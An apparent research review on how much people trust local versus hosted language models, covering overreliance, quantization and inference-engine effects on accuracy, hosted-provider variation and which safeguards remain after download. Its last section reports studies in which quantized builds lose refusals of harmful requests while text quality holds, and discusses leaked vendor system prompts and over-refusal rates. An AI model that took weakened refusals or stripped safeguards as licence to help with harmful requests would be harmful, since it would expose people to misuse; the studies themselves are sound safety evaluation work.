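Most people express moderate trust in chatbots when researchers ask them directly. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, while 38% did on personal relationships. On most topics, people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots. A survey of attitudes can't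 show whether people trust chatbots too much, because that depends on how accurate the chatbots are on each topic.

Noticing errors doesn't always lower trust. Ryser and colleagues asked 187 ChatGPT users how hallucinations had affected their trust. It was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20%, and much lower for 31%. Some of the 49% had probably never noticed a hallucination. But 68% of the sample had, so at least 17% of the sample, or a quarter of those who had noticed one, kept the same level of trust.

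Unchanged trust isn't necessarily misplaced, since one respondent had been very sceptical from the start. Others seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts and wondered whether to give it up altogether.

### Why stated trust and reliance come apart

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list reasons people rely on a model that have little to do with believing it, such as saving time, reducing workload and exploring what it can do. They also describe reliance as a decision that depends on how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake.

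A simple version of that decision puts numbers on the stakes and the effort of checking. Suppose someone believes that an answer is right with probability *p*. Acting on a wrong answer would cost them *L*, and checking would cost *c* and always expose an error. They do best to accept the answer unchecked when the expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking:

$$(1-p)\,L < c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

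If checking takes five minutes and a mistake wastes ten, it makes sense to accept an answer without checking when it seems more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake wastes 500 minutes, the threshold is 99%. Whether someone checks an answer should therefore depend on the stakes as well as on how much they trust the model.

Running a model locally could change how readily people check its answers without changing how much they trust it. Someone who asks a local model about their blood test to keep the question private may not want to type it into a search engine. They may then act on the model's answer without checking it, even if they trust it no more than they would trust ChatGPT's. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by recording which answers local users check and how.

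### What carries over to a local model

Language models learn to write fluently in training, so a downloaded model is already fluent. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially novices. Answers may arrive more slowly on a home computer. Researchers have tried delaying AI recommendations to reduce overreliance, but nobody seems to have tested whether the delay caused by slow hardware helps.

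Fluency may mislead people more when the model is small. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports research on how people infer one ability from another. If a friend is fussy about grammar, you might assume they also construct sentences well, and people form beliefs about language models in a similar way. A small local model that writes a polished letter could therefore seem to know as much medicine as a large hosted one that writes equally well. People may also carry over expectations from ChatGPT. Both effects are plausible, but the MIT article doesn't cover local users.

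Ibrahim and colleagues also blame sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, because it reinforces what people already believe and discourages them from examining the answer. Running a model locally doesn't remove a tendency it acquired in training. Users who control the system prompt could reduce sycophancy by asking for criticism, or increase it by asking for a loyal assistant.

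Repetition is another misleading sign of accuracy, and local users may encounter it more often. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025), five participants saw several generated answers to a question about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another took ten consistent responses as a sign that the model was drawing on a reliable source. These are only a few people's remarks, but their reasoning is understandable because agreement between independent witnesses is good evidence.

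Repeated answers from one model are not independent. At a temperature near zero, the model will repeat a wrong answer as steadily as a right one. Asking again is very cheap on a local machine. Lee and colleagues report that one member of r/LocalLLaMA described processing eight billion tokens for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest vendor would have charged $400. A user who treats ten matching answers as ten checks can therefore become very confident at almost no cost.

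### Skill, choice and ownership

Self-hosting usually takes some technical skill, but that skill may not protect people from overtrust. In the law school experiment, participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people recognize AI-generated video, found that people who reported higher AI literacy did better at the task but were also more overconfident.

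Both studies relied on self-reported AI literacy, and people who rate their AI literacy highly may rate themselves highly on everything. Fernandes and colleagues also used a questionnaire meant for non-experts, which may not capture what experienced self-hosting users know.

Training people is a better test than asking how much they know, but the results conflict. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study by Aru and others in which a short course did not reduce students' overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

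Knowing the subject probably protects people from being misled by a model better than knowing the software does, as it did with the error about Kekkonen in Kivimäki's study. Someone who understands quantization thoroughly may still not know which potassium readings are dangerous.

Choosing a model deliberately could improve calibration too. Someone who has tried three builds on their own work has seen each one fail, information that a new ChatGPT user lacks. But people may grow attached to their choice and explain away its mistakes. There is no direct evidence for either effect among local users.

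Low expectations are better documented than overtrust. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA found open models weaker in general and also complained about the models' poor knowledge of other languages and cultures. But people can expect less of a local model than of a hosted one and still overtrust it. If someone expects 90% accuracy from a hosted model and 80% from their own, but their own is 60% accurate, they overestimate it by 20 percentage points.

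A sense of ownership might raise trust. Running a model can take a lot of money and effort. One forum member reckoned that a computer with Apple's M4 chip would have to run at full capacity for six years to cost less than using OpenAI's models, and others struggled with complicated installation. People who have put that much into a system may want to believe that it works well, though this too is conjecture. Fernandes and colleagues cite experiments in which people overestimated the benefit of a sham AI system. Belief in a system can therefore inflate people's judgement of it, but those experiments didn't test ownership.

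### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare how well users of local and hosted models calibrate their trust, or to show people the same answers labelled "local" and "cloud". The nearest comparison is in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025), where people rated three home assistants: one that ran in the cloud, one that ran entirely locally, and the researchers' own, which ran mainly at home with some help from the cloud. They were more confident in the privacy of the researchers' assistant than in that of the cloud one. This doesn't show whether they would have believed more of its mistakes, and the three assistants didn't give the same answers.

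Researchers have previously tested the effect of changing only what people hear about a system. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI writing tool when researchers told them about values it might have. A "local" label could raise or lower reliance, since it suggests privacy to some people and a weaker model to others.

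To test whether people trust an answer differently when it is labelled as coming from a laptop rather than a data centre, researchers could run the same build of an open-weight model in both places with the same settings. They would keep 40 answers that were word for word the same on both, 28 of them right and 12 wrong. Either label would then be true, so the experiment would need no deception. Each participant would see all 40 answers under one randomly chosen label, with the same interface and delay. To measure trust, researchers would ask participants to estimate the chance that each answer was right. To measure reliance, they would then let participants either accept the answer or give up a little of their payment to look it up.

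The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose people accept 60% of the wrong answers under one label and 70% under the other, a difference *d* of 0.10 around an average *p* of 0.65. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions about wrong answers needed under each label is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.2275}{0.01} \approx 357$$

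This calculation treats every decision as independent, but some people accept more than others. If two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2 and each person makes 12 decisions, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, to about 1,140 decisions or 96 people per label. Detecting a ten-point difference in the label's effect between self-hosting users and other people would take about four times as many participants, or nearly 800.

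Researchers would also have to look at the right answers. If the "local" label made people reject right and wrong answers equally often, it would have made them warier but no better at telling the two apart. A third label, for a hosted model whose provider keeps no record of the conversation, would help separate the effect of privacy from that of location.

A label can't reproduce the experience of choosing a model and getting it to work. To study ownership, researchers could let half the participants pick and configure a model, give the other half one ready-made, and then show everyone the same stored answers. This would involve some deception, because the participants' choices wouldn't affect the answers they saw.

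Measuring overtrust among people who already run models would be simpler. Researchers could ask them to read 100 questions and predict how many their own build will answer correctly, then run the build on those questions to check. Giving ChatGPT users the same test would show which group is better calibrated, although any difference might come from the kind of people who choose to run their own models.

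## Does a downloaded copy answer as accurately as the model that was tested?

A downloaded copy is usually almost as accurate as the model its developer tested. In one comparison of different builds of an 8-billion-parameter model, every build that kept at least 4 bits per weight had an average score within 1.5 points of the original's. Models with around a billion parameters can lose far more accuracy, and so can larger ones when the software changes the prompt or applies an unsuitable default setting. Two copies with the same score often get different questions right.

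These findings come from running models on test questions. They describe how reliable a copy is, but they don't show how far people trust it, because no users were studied.

### How one name can lead to different answers

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. Someone then has to convert them to a format such as GGUF and round them to lower precision so the model fits on a home computer. Willison notes in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025) that most AI labs leave this work to volunteers and outside companies.

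A simple 4-bit format in llama.cpp, which Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes, splits the weights into blocks of 32. It stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, and each block has one scale that turns the whole numbers back into weights. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, use blocks of 64 and set the scale *s* from the largest weight in the block. For *b* bits, the restored weight is

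$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{\,b-1}-1}$$

At 4 bits the divisor is 7. If a block holds four weights and the largest is 0.70, the scale is 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored as | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

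A model multiplies its weights by incoming numbers and adds up the results. With inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 5, the original weights give 0.60 and the restored ones give 0.40. If this were the score of a text fragment and another fragment scored 0.50, the rounding would have changed which came first. At 8 bits the same weights give 0.595, so the order would stay the same.

Each extra bit roughly halves the gap between neighbouring values, which cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter. Block size matters too, because one large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole block. If the 0.70 were 1.40, the scale would double and 0.12 would round to 0.20. Khan and colleagues rounded two models, and 16% of the weights in the smaller one became exactly zero at 4 bits.

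After conversion, the application wraps the question in a chat template and perhaps a system prompt, so two applications can send different text to the same weights.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists the default settings that several engines apply to Meta's Llama 3.2 1B when the user sets nothing. The default temperature is 0.6 in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, 0.8 in Ollama and 1.0 in vLLM. Transformers stops after 20 tokens and vLLM after 16, which is barely a sentence, while Ollama has no limit. The default context window can also be too short for a long question, in which case part of the question never reaches the model.

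Even with the same weights, text and settings, two engines may do the arithmetic in different orders. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01.

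Such differences are tiny, but they can change which fragment the model picks when two have almost equal scores. The model then continues from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the graphics card, the number of cards or the number of questions processed together can alter the answers. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

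A downloaded copy may also answer differently from the tested model because benchmarks often process several questions together in a batch, whereas a person at home usually asks one at a time. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that models quantized with one common 8-bit method gave different answers depending on which questions shared a batch. In six models, rearranging the batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantizing from 16 bits had. The 4-bit method they tested did not have this problem.

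### What quantization costs in accuracy

Kurt made 13 builds of Llama 3.1 8B with llama.cpp and ran each on five benchmarks covering school mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness.

| Bits per weight | Builds | File size (GiB) | Average score | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | – | 15.0 | 69.5 | 77.6 | 54.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 7.9 | 69.4 | 77.5 | 54.8 |
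| 6 | 1 | 6.1 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 54.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.2–5.6 | 69.0–69.9 | 75.7–79.1 | 53.9–54.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.3–4.8 | 68.0–69.2 | 75.7–77.4 | 52.7–55.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4–4.0 | 65.5–68.8 | 68.3–74.1 | 54.1–54.8 |

Most of the score differences among builds from 4 to 16 bits are too small to be meaningful. The mathematics test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a margin of error of just over two points, which is enough to explain why some 5-bit builds scored higher than the original. The weakest 3-bit build lost more than nine points in mathematics, well outside that margin. It lost less than one point in truthfulness, so a user who tested it only on factual questions could easily miss the damage.

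Smaller models lose more accuracy when compressed. Khan and colleagues tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. At 6 bits, neither lost any accuracy. At 4 bits, the model with 1.7 billion parameters lost 5.6 points, and the one with 0.6 billion lost 14.3, falling from 49.4% to 35.1%. At 3 bits, both did about as well as random guessing.

About half of the smaller model's loss at 4 bits came from a tendency to pick the same answer letter whichever option was there. Asking each question four times with the options in a different order, then averaging, raised its accuracy to 47.8%. The 16-bit version scored 54.8% by the same method, so the gap shrank from 14.3 to 7.0 points. This problem would not affect people who ask open questions, although other problems may.

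Khan and colleagues used the simplest kind of rounding, and better methods lose less accuracy. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 76 quantized configurations from five model families. At the same number of bits, some configurations kept nearly all of their original performance and others lost much of it, depending on the model's size, the quantization method and the task.

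A crude rounding method can also make a large model much less accurate. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B lost substantial accuracy under simple 4-bit rounding, although it has more than 50 times as many parameters as Khan and colleagues' smaller model. GPTQ, which uses sample text to decide how to round, generally did less damage, so "4-bit" in a file's name is only a rough guide to the model's accuracy.

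### Truthfulness

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark as true or false simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. The table gives the percentage marked correctly. Ranges show the results for two builds made with different methods.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 95.1–96.8 | 68.5–85.1 |
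| Mistral 7B (version 2) | 95.2 | 94.5–94.9 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.2 |

Models quantized to 4 bits showed little noticeable loss of accuracy. At 2 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model still did well, but the small ones did not. These 2-bit builds used recent and fairly elaborate quantization methods. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) tested factual recall in models quantized with GPTQ, and all its 2-bit models of 7 to 9 billion parameters failed.

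The 4-bit results had one odd exception. Fu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on pairs of statements joined with "and". The original model judged 91.8% of the pairs correctly, one 4-bit build 93.4%, and another 4-bit build, made with a different method, 73.7%.

TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test that Kurt used, consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38.6% of questions correctly at 16 bits, about 36.4% at 4 bits and 31 to 32% at 2 bits. Another model classified 60.1% of the answers Llama wrote itself as truthful at 16 bits, and just over 59% at 4 bits.

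Abbas and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Going from 16 to 4 bits made no statistically significant difference to any model's TruthfulQA score. This matters because one would most expect harm in models this small.

Their other truthfulness test, in which models chose between a correct answer and a made-up one, shows how much the conclusion can depend on scoring. Quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits raised its accuracy by 9.8 points when Abbas and colleagues compared the average probability that the model gave to the words of each answer. It lowered accuracy by 13.6 points when the model had to choose between lettered options. The model, questions and rounding were the same in both cases. A reported effect of quantization on small models' truthfulness may therefore depend more on the test than on the models.

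Most of these tests give the model a list of possible answers, which may hide errors that appear when it has to produce an exact name. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) counted how often models invented a package in commands for installing software. The rate rose moderately at 8 bits and sharply at 4 bits, and small models became nearly unusable for the task. This result is more relevant than a stable TruthfulQA score to someone who uses a local model to write commands.

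The same may be true of agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports that 8-bit quantization did almost no harm, but that damage appeared between 8 and 4 bits. On 114 telecom tasks, Google's Gemma-4-31B tried to use tools it didn't have about 17.6 percentage points more often. Many of these attempts involved actions that only the customer could take.

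### Confidence

Compressing a model to 4 or 8 bits mostly doesn't seem to harm its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy and can worsen even when accuracy doesn't. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on five tasks. The 4-bit builds were usually slightly less confident than the originals. Calibration improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the changes were generally small.

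The exceptions were specific to a model and a task. In the 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B, confidence fell by 13% and accuracy by 14% when recognizing toxic comments. Phi-2, a small model, lost 17% of its accuracy at judging film reviews at 8 bits, so using more bits did not always reduce the damage.

Abbas and colleagues again report a nearly null result. Of the 80 changes in expected calibration error they measured, 11 looked significant, compared with about four expected by chance, but these included both improvements and declines. The two largest apparent losses came from a shift towards one of the possible answers, not from the models becoming generally worse at telling when they were right.

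Users most need a model's confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama 3 8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 5-bit and 16-bit precision and measured this with the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Subject | AUC at 5 bits | AUC at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.71 | 0.68 |
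| History | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Geography | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Science | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The confidence scores were about equally useful in both versions, and the order of the subjects stayed the same. With only four subjects, two unrelated orders would match by chance one time in 24, so the matching order is weak evidence. On Cacioli's second measure, which adjusts for how hard each subject is, arts went from last place to first. That measure becomes unstable when its adjustment is based on small numbers, as it was for science. Cacioli made the comparison only after a planned experiment had failed, and it covered one model.

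### The same weights in different software

Masoudian and colleagues excluded quantization from their study to isolate the effect of the software. They took three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and ran each at 16 bits through five software stacks on the same graphics card. They used Transformers as the reference and compared it with vLLM, Ollama and two wrappers, LangChain and a convenience wrapper around Transformers. Six benchmarks covered factual knowledge and social bias.

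The team used four generation modes. The first turned random sampling off, the second turned it on with identical settings everywhere, the third fixed only the maximum answer length, and the fourth left every setting at its default. The team put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each stack with the reference on 11 measures per model, or 33 in total.

| Software | Average gap, Llama | Average gap, Gemma | Average gap, Qwen | Significant differences, sampling off | Significant differences, defaults |
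|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience wrapper | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 of 33 | 19 of 33 |
| LangChain | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 16 of 33 | 18 of 33 |
| vLLM | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 10 of 33 | 22 of 33 |
| Ollama | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 20 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

The table shows the gaps with sampling off. Moving to Ollama shifted Llama's scores by an average of 5.5 points out of 100 and the other two models' scores by about one point. Many of the 20 statistically significant differences must therefore be small. One of the benchmarks has more than 58,000 questions, enough to make even a trivial gap significant.

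Ollama's gap has at least two possible sources. Ollama loaded its own 16-bit GGUF files, while the other stacks used the original weights, and it also handled the prompt and did the arithmetic differently. The study can't separate the effect of the file conversion from that of the engine, but this hardly matters to someone who has decided to use Ollama, because they get both.

The LangChain result is easier to interpret because LangChain used the same weights and engine as the reference. It differed only in how it prepared the prompt, yet it changed Llama's scores almost as much as Ollama did. With vLLM, Llama's and Gemma's scores barely changed but Qwen's did, which Masoudian and colleagues attribute to differences in arithmetic.

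The figures for default settings are less informative about accuracy because some of them compare a cut-off answer with a complete one. By default, the reference stopped after 20 tokens, while Ollama had no limit. The convenience wrapper also differed from the reference on 19 measures, although the study lists the same defaults for both, so something other than the listed settings must have caused the difference.

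In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and found the causes of some of the gaps. They used 16-bit weights, turned sampling off and applied the chat template themselves, so every engine should have received the same text. The largest gap was in DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a reasoning model that solved 78.5% of the school mathematics problems in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama.

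Ollama had added a marker for the start of the text, although the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which makes the engine less likely to reuse fragments of text. This can harm worked solutions, which have to repeat their numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the original gap of 16.6 points, so the effects probably overlap.

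For Llama 3.1 8B, the extra marker caused most of the drop in accuracy. The model scored 84.2% in Transformers and 74.3% in Ollama, and removing the marker recovered 8.3 points. The 4-bit builds in Kurt's study lost at most two points on the same kind of mathematics test, even though they discard three quarters of the bits.

Many combinations showed no such problem. Qwen3 30B scored between 91.7% and 91.8% on the mathematics test in every engine, and Qwen3 4B varied by less than half a point. No engine was best for every model. After correcting the defaults, Pape and colleagues still found differences due to arithmetic, but these were usually a few points at most and had no consistent direction. Their science test has 198 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by half a point.

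When members of r/LocalLLaMA compare builds that they ran in different software, the software alone could therefore account for a difference of ten points.

### Why experience with one build may not carry over

An unchanged score can hide many changed answers. If a share *b* of the answers go from right to wrong and a share *c* go from wrong to right, then

$$\text{change in score} = c - b, \qquad \text{answers that flip} = c + b$$

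In Abbas and colleagues' tests, quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits lowered its TruthfulQA score by only 0.6 points, but 5.5% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so about 25 answers went from right to wrong and about 20 from wrong to right. Across the eight models tested, between 3% and 8% of answers flipped.

Changing the engine can have a larger effect. In Pape and colleagues' worst case, the DeepSeek model gave a different answer in Ollama than in Transformers on more than 360 of 1,319 problems. Masoudian and colleagues found that the share of changed answers nearly always exceeded the change in score.

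Khan and colleagues provide a rough test of whether someone who has learned which questions a 16-bit build handles badly can still rely on that knowledge after switching to 4 bits. They called a question fragile if the model changed its answer when they reordered the options, and compared how fragile each question was in the two versions. The correlation was 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so much of the pattern carried over, but only 0.20 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

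They also made two copies of the smaller model with equally large random errors in the weights. The correlation between the two was only 0.15, so they had different weak spots.

A model's general weaknesses may carry over to a smaller build more reliably than its correct answers to particular questions. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* reports that quantization made the agent commit its usual errors more often but did not create new kinds. Someone who knows that a model invents tools or is poor at arithmetic can reasonably expect the same of a smaller build. They have less reason to assume that the smaller build will get a particular question right just because the larger one did.

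No study appears to have tracked whether users adjust their trust when they change builds.

### Which hosted version is the standard?

People who worry that their local copy is worse than the hosted version may not realize that many companies often host the same open-weight model. In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b from several of these companies on a mathematics competition, and Willison described the results. Six providers had a median score of 93.3%. Amazon had 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure had 80.0%, and a company that sells compressed models had 36.7%.

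Azure's low score came from an old version of vLLM, which ignored the request for high reasoning effort and used medium instead. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days. A customer who compared a local copy with Azure before the fix would have misjudged the copy.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured hosted open-weight models on a wider scale from October to December 2025, using records from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to different providers. Some DeepSeek models were available from 23 companies. Prices were mostly close to the developer's own, but speed, context length and error handling varied. Some providers returned an empty reply with a success code, so an application could mistake a failure for an answer.

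Li and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct, and they work for the company that runs AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that providers differ. The variation in context length still matters for accuracy, because a provider with a shorter window may be unable to handle a long document even if it runs the same weights as its competitors.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compared providers' actual output with a copy they trusted. They sent 2,000 prompts to five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, with sampling off. They then ran each company's answers through their own 16-bit copy and checked every fragment. If their copy gave fragment *i* the score *z*, and the provider had chosen fragment *t*, the distance was

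$$d = \max_i z_i - z_t$$

The distance is zero when the provider chose the token that the trusted copy ranked first. The team capped very large distances and averaged over about 500,000 tokens per provider. They ran the same measurement on their own quantized copies to see how much distance ordinary rounding produces.

Groq came close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow matched an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A large difference from the reference shows that a provider ran the model differently, but not that its answers were worse. A self-hosting user's copy with the newest template could differ a lot from one of these services without anything being wrong with either.

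The same provider can also give different answers to the same question. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times each. They set the temperature to zero and sent the requests through OpenRouter, which distributed them among 33 providers. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single providers.

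On the researchers' own hardware, the labels were identical in every repetition. Someone comparing a fixed local setup with the hosted service on this kind of task at temperature zero may therefore need only one answer per question from the local setup, but many from the hosted service.

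## Which safeguards remain when the vendor's layers are gone?

Trained habits, such as refusing harmful requests and giving cautious advice about health, are in the weights, so they come with the download. The vendor's system prompt, moderation layer and account monitoring stay on the vendor's computers. For someone who only wants reliable advice, the system prompt is probably the biggest loss, because vendors use it to ask the model for accuracy and to supply current information. The moderation layer and account monitoring mostly prevent misuse.

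Quantization can weaken or strengthen a model's trained refusals without making its answers read any worse. Nearly all the evidence here comes from running models on test requests and reading vendors' prompts, and none of it comes from people who run their own models.

### What each safeguard does for an ordinary question

| Safeguard | Comes with the download? | What it does for someone asking about a blood test |
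|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Little, unless the model mistakes the question for a harmful one |
| Trained caution | Yes | May lead the model to express doubt or suggest seeing a doctor |
| System prompt | No, though the build may contain another one | Can supply the date, ask for accuracy and explain how to search the web |
| Filters | No | Can stop a dangerous answer, or wrongly stop a harmless question |
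| Account monitoring | No | Almost nothing |

OpenAI ran its main tests of the gpt-oss models with only their default system prompt, so the scores give a rough idea of what the models can do without ChatGPT's other layers. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.6% on the part of HealthBench that several physicians had agreed on, but only 10.8% on the hardest conversations. The model therefore shows a good deal of sound medical behaviour on its own, but a person with a difficult case shouldn't count on it.

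Filters would not help much with those difficult cases. They screen for dangerous content, so a false but innocent-looking statement about potassium will normally pass. Losing a filter can also help an ordinary user, since Anthropic's biology filter used to send some harmless questions to a weaker model.

Account monitoring lets a vendor restrict customers it suspects of misuse. OpenAI acknowledges that once people have downloaded gpt-oss, it can't add protections to their copies or revoke access. Losing these controls makes misuse much harder to prevent, but it hardly matters in the blood test example.

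### What goes missing with the system prompt

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 vendors. A simple program sorted the text by purpose. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and how to use them, and about 5% with safety policy.

Patsakis and colleagues also counted 4,725 rules with strong wording such as "NEVER" or "IMPORTANT", of which 229 concerned accuracy or made-up information and 56 concerned harmful content. A user who runs a model without a system prompt may therefore lose more instructions about accuracy than about harmful content. The counts are approximate, because the program sorted only 35 of 48 sample passages correctly and the leaked text may be incomplete. Many of the prompts also belong to coding tools, and the study didn't test whether the accuracy rules make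 answers more accurate.

Copying a vendor's published prompt into a local application would restore only part of what the vendor uses. For five Claude models, Anthropic's published prompts averaged about 3,100 words, while the leaked versions averaged about 20,200. Most of the extra text describes tools, so it would be useless to a local model that doesn't have them.

An earlier version of Anthropic's page on system prompts lists the current date among the information that Claude receives at the start of every conversation. The training data for gpt-oss ends in June 2024, and the model can't calculate how old its information is unless the prompt gives today's date.

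A missing system prompt may affect how people judge open models. On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) write in *compar:IA* that the site at first ran open-weight models without system prompts, while proprietary models typically came with default instructions, and that this "may have disadvantaged open models in certain contexts". One model, Chocolatine, needed a custom prompt to perform comparably. The site has since made its use of system prompts more consistent.

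Termignon and colleagues don't say how large the disadvantage was. It may have had little to do with accuracy, since they warn that voters may favour longer and more confident answers. They also couldn't tell whether the proprietary services were doing something else to the questions or answers.

Self-hosting users can easily compare a bare model with a finished product, for example by asking a local model a question with an empty system prompt and then asking ChatGPT the same question. They may conclude that the local model is worse than it is.

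### Can users write their own safety prompt?

Users can fill the empty space themselves, but a prompt about safety mostly makes a model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. They calculated

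$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower *c* means that it is more willing to refuse either kind.

Prompts that put refusing first gave an average *c* of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that put answering first. For a model with the study's average *d′* of about 2.37, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81%, and of safe requests from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also made models more likely to refuse, without significantly improving their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Prompts that told a model to answer only when the evidence supported it gave a slightly lower *d′* than prompts that just encouraged answering.

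The choice of model mattered far more. Among the open-weight models, *d′* ranged from 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 3.02 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. The smaller Gemma 4 12B scored 2.82. If the DeepSeek model and Gemma 4 12B each refused 5% of safe requests, these figures imply that the DeepSeek model would refuse about 25% of unsafe ones and Gemma about 88%. Someone who cares about refusals should therefore spend more time choosing the model than wording the prompt.

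A language model classified this study's responses and agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105. The general finding fits *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which examined the internal processing of 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Instructions about persona or format changed that processing deeply, but safety instructions barely affected it.

For someone who wants advice, telling the model to ask clarifying questions may be more useful. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, prompts that called for such questions raised the share of responses containing them from 32% to 47%. A model is likely to give better advice about a potassium reading if it first asks about kidney disease and current medicines. However, Gupta and Tanwisuth were testing safety, so their results don't show whether the questions led to better answers.

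### Do good answers show that refusals are intact?

Good answers are weak evidence that a build still refuses what the original refused. People notice when a build writes badly, but most never send it a harmful request, so they are unlikely to notice if its refusals have changed.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality improved or fell by less than two percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

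| Model | Format | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
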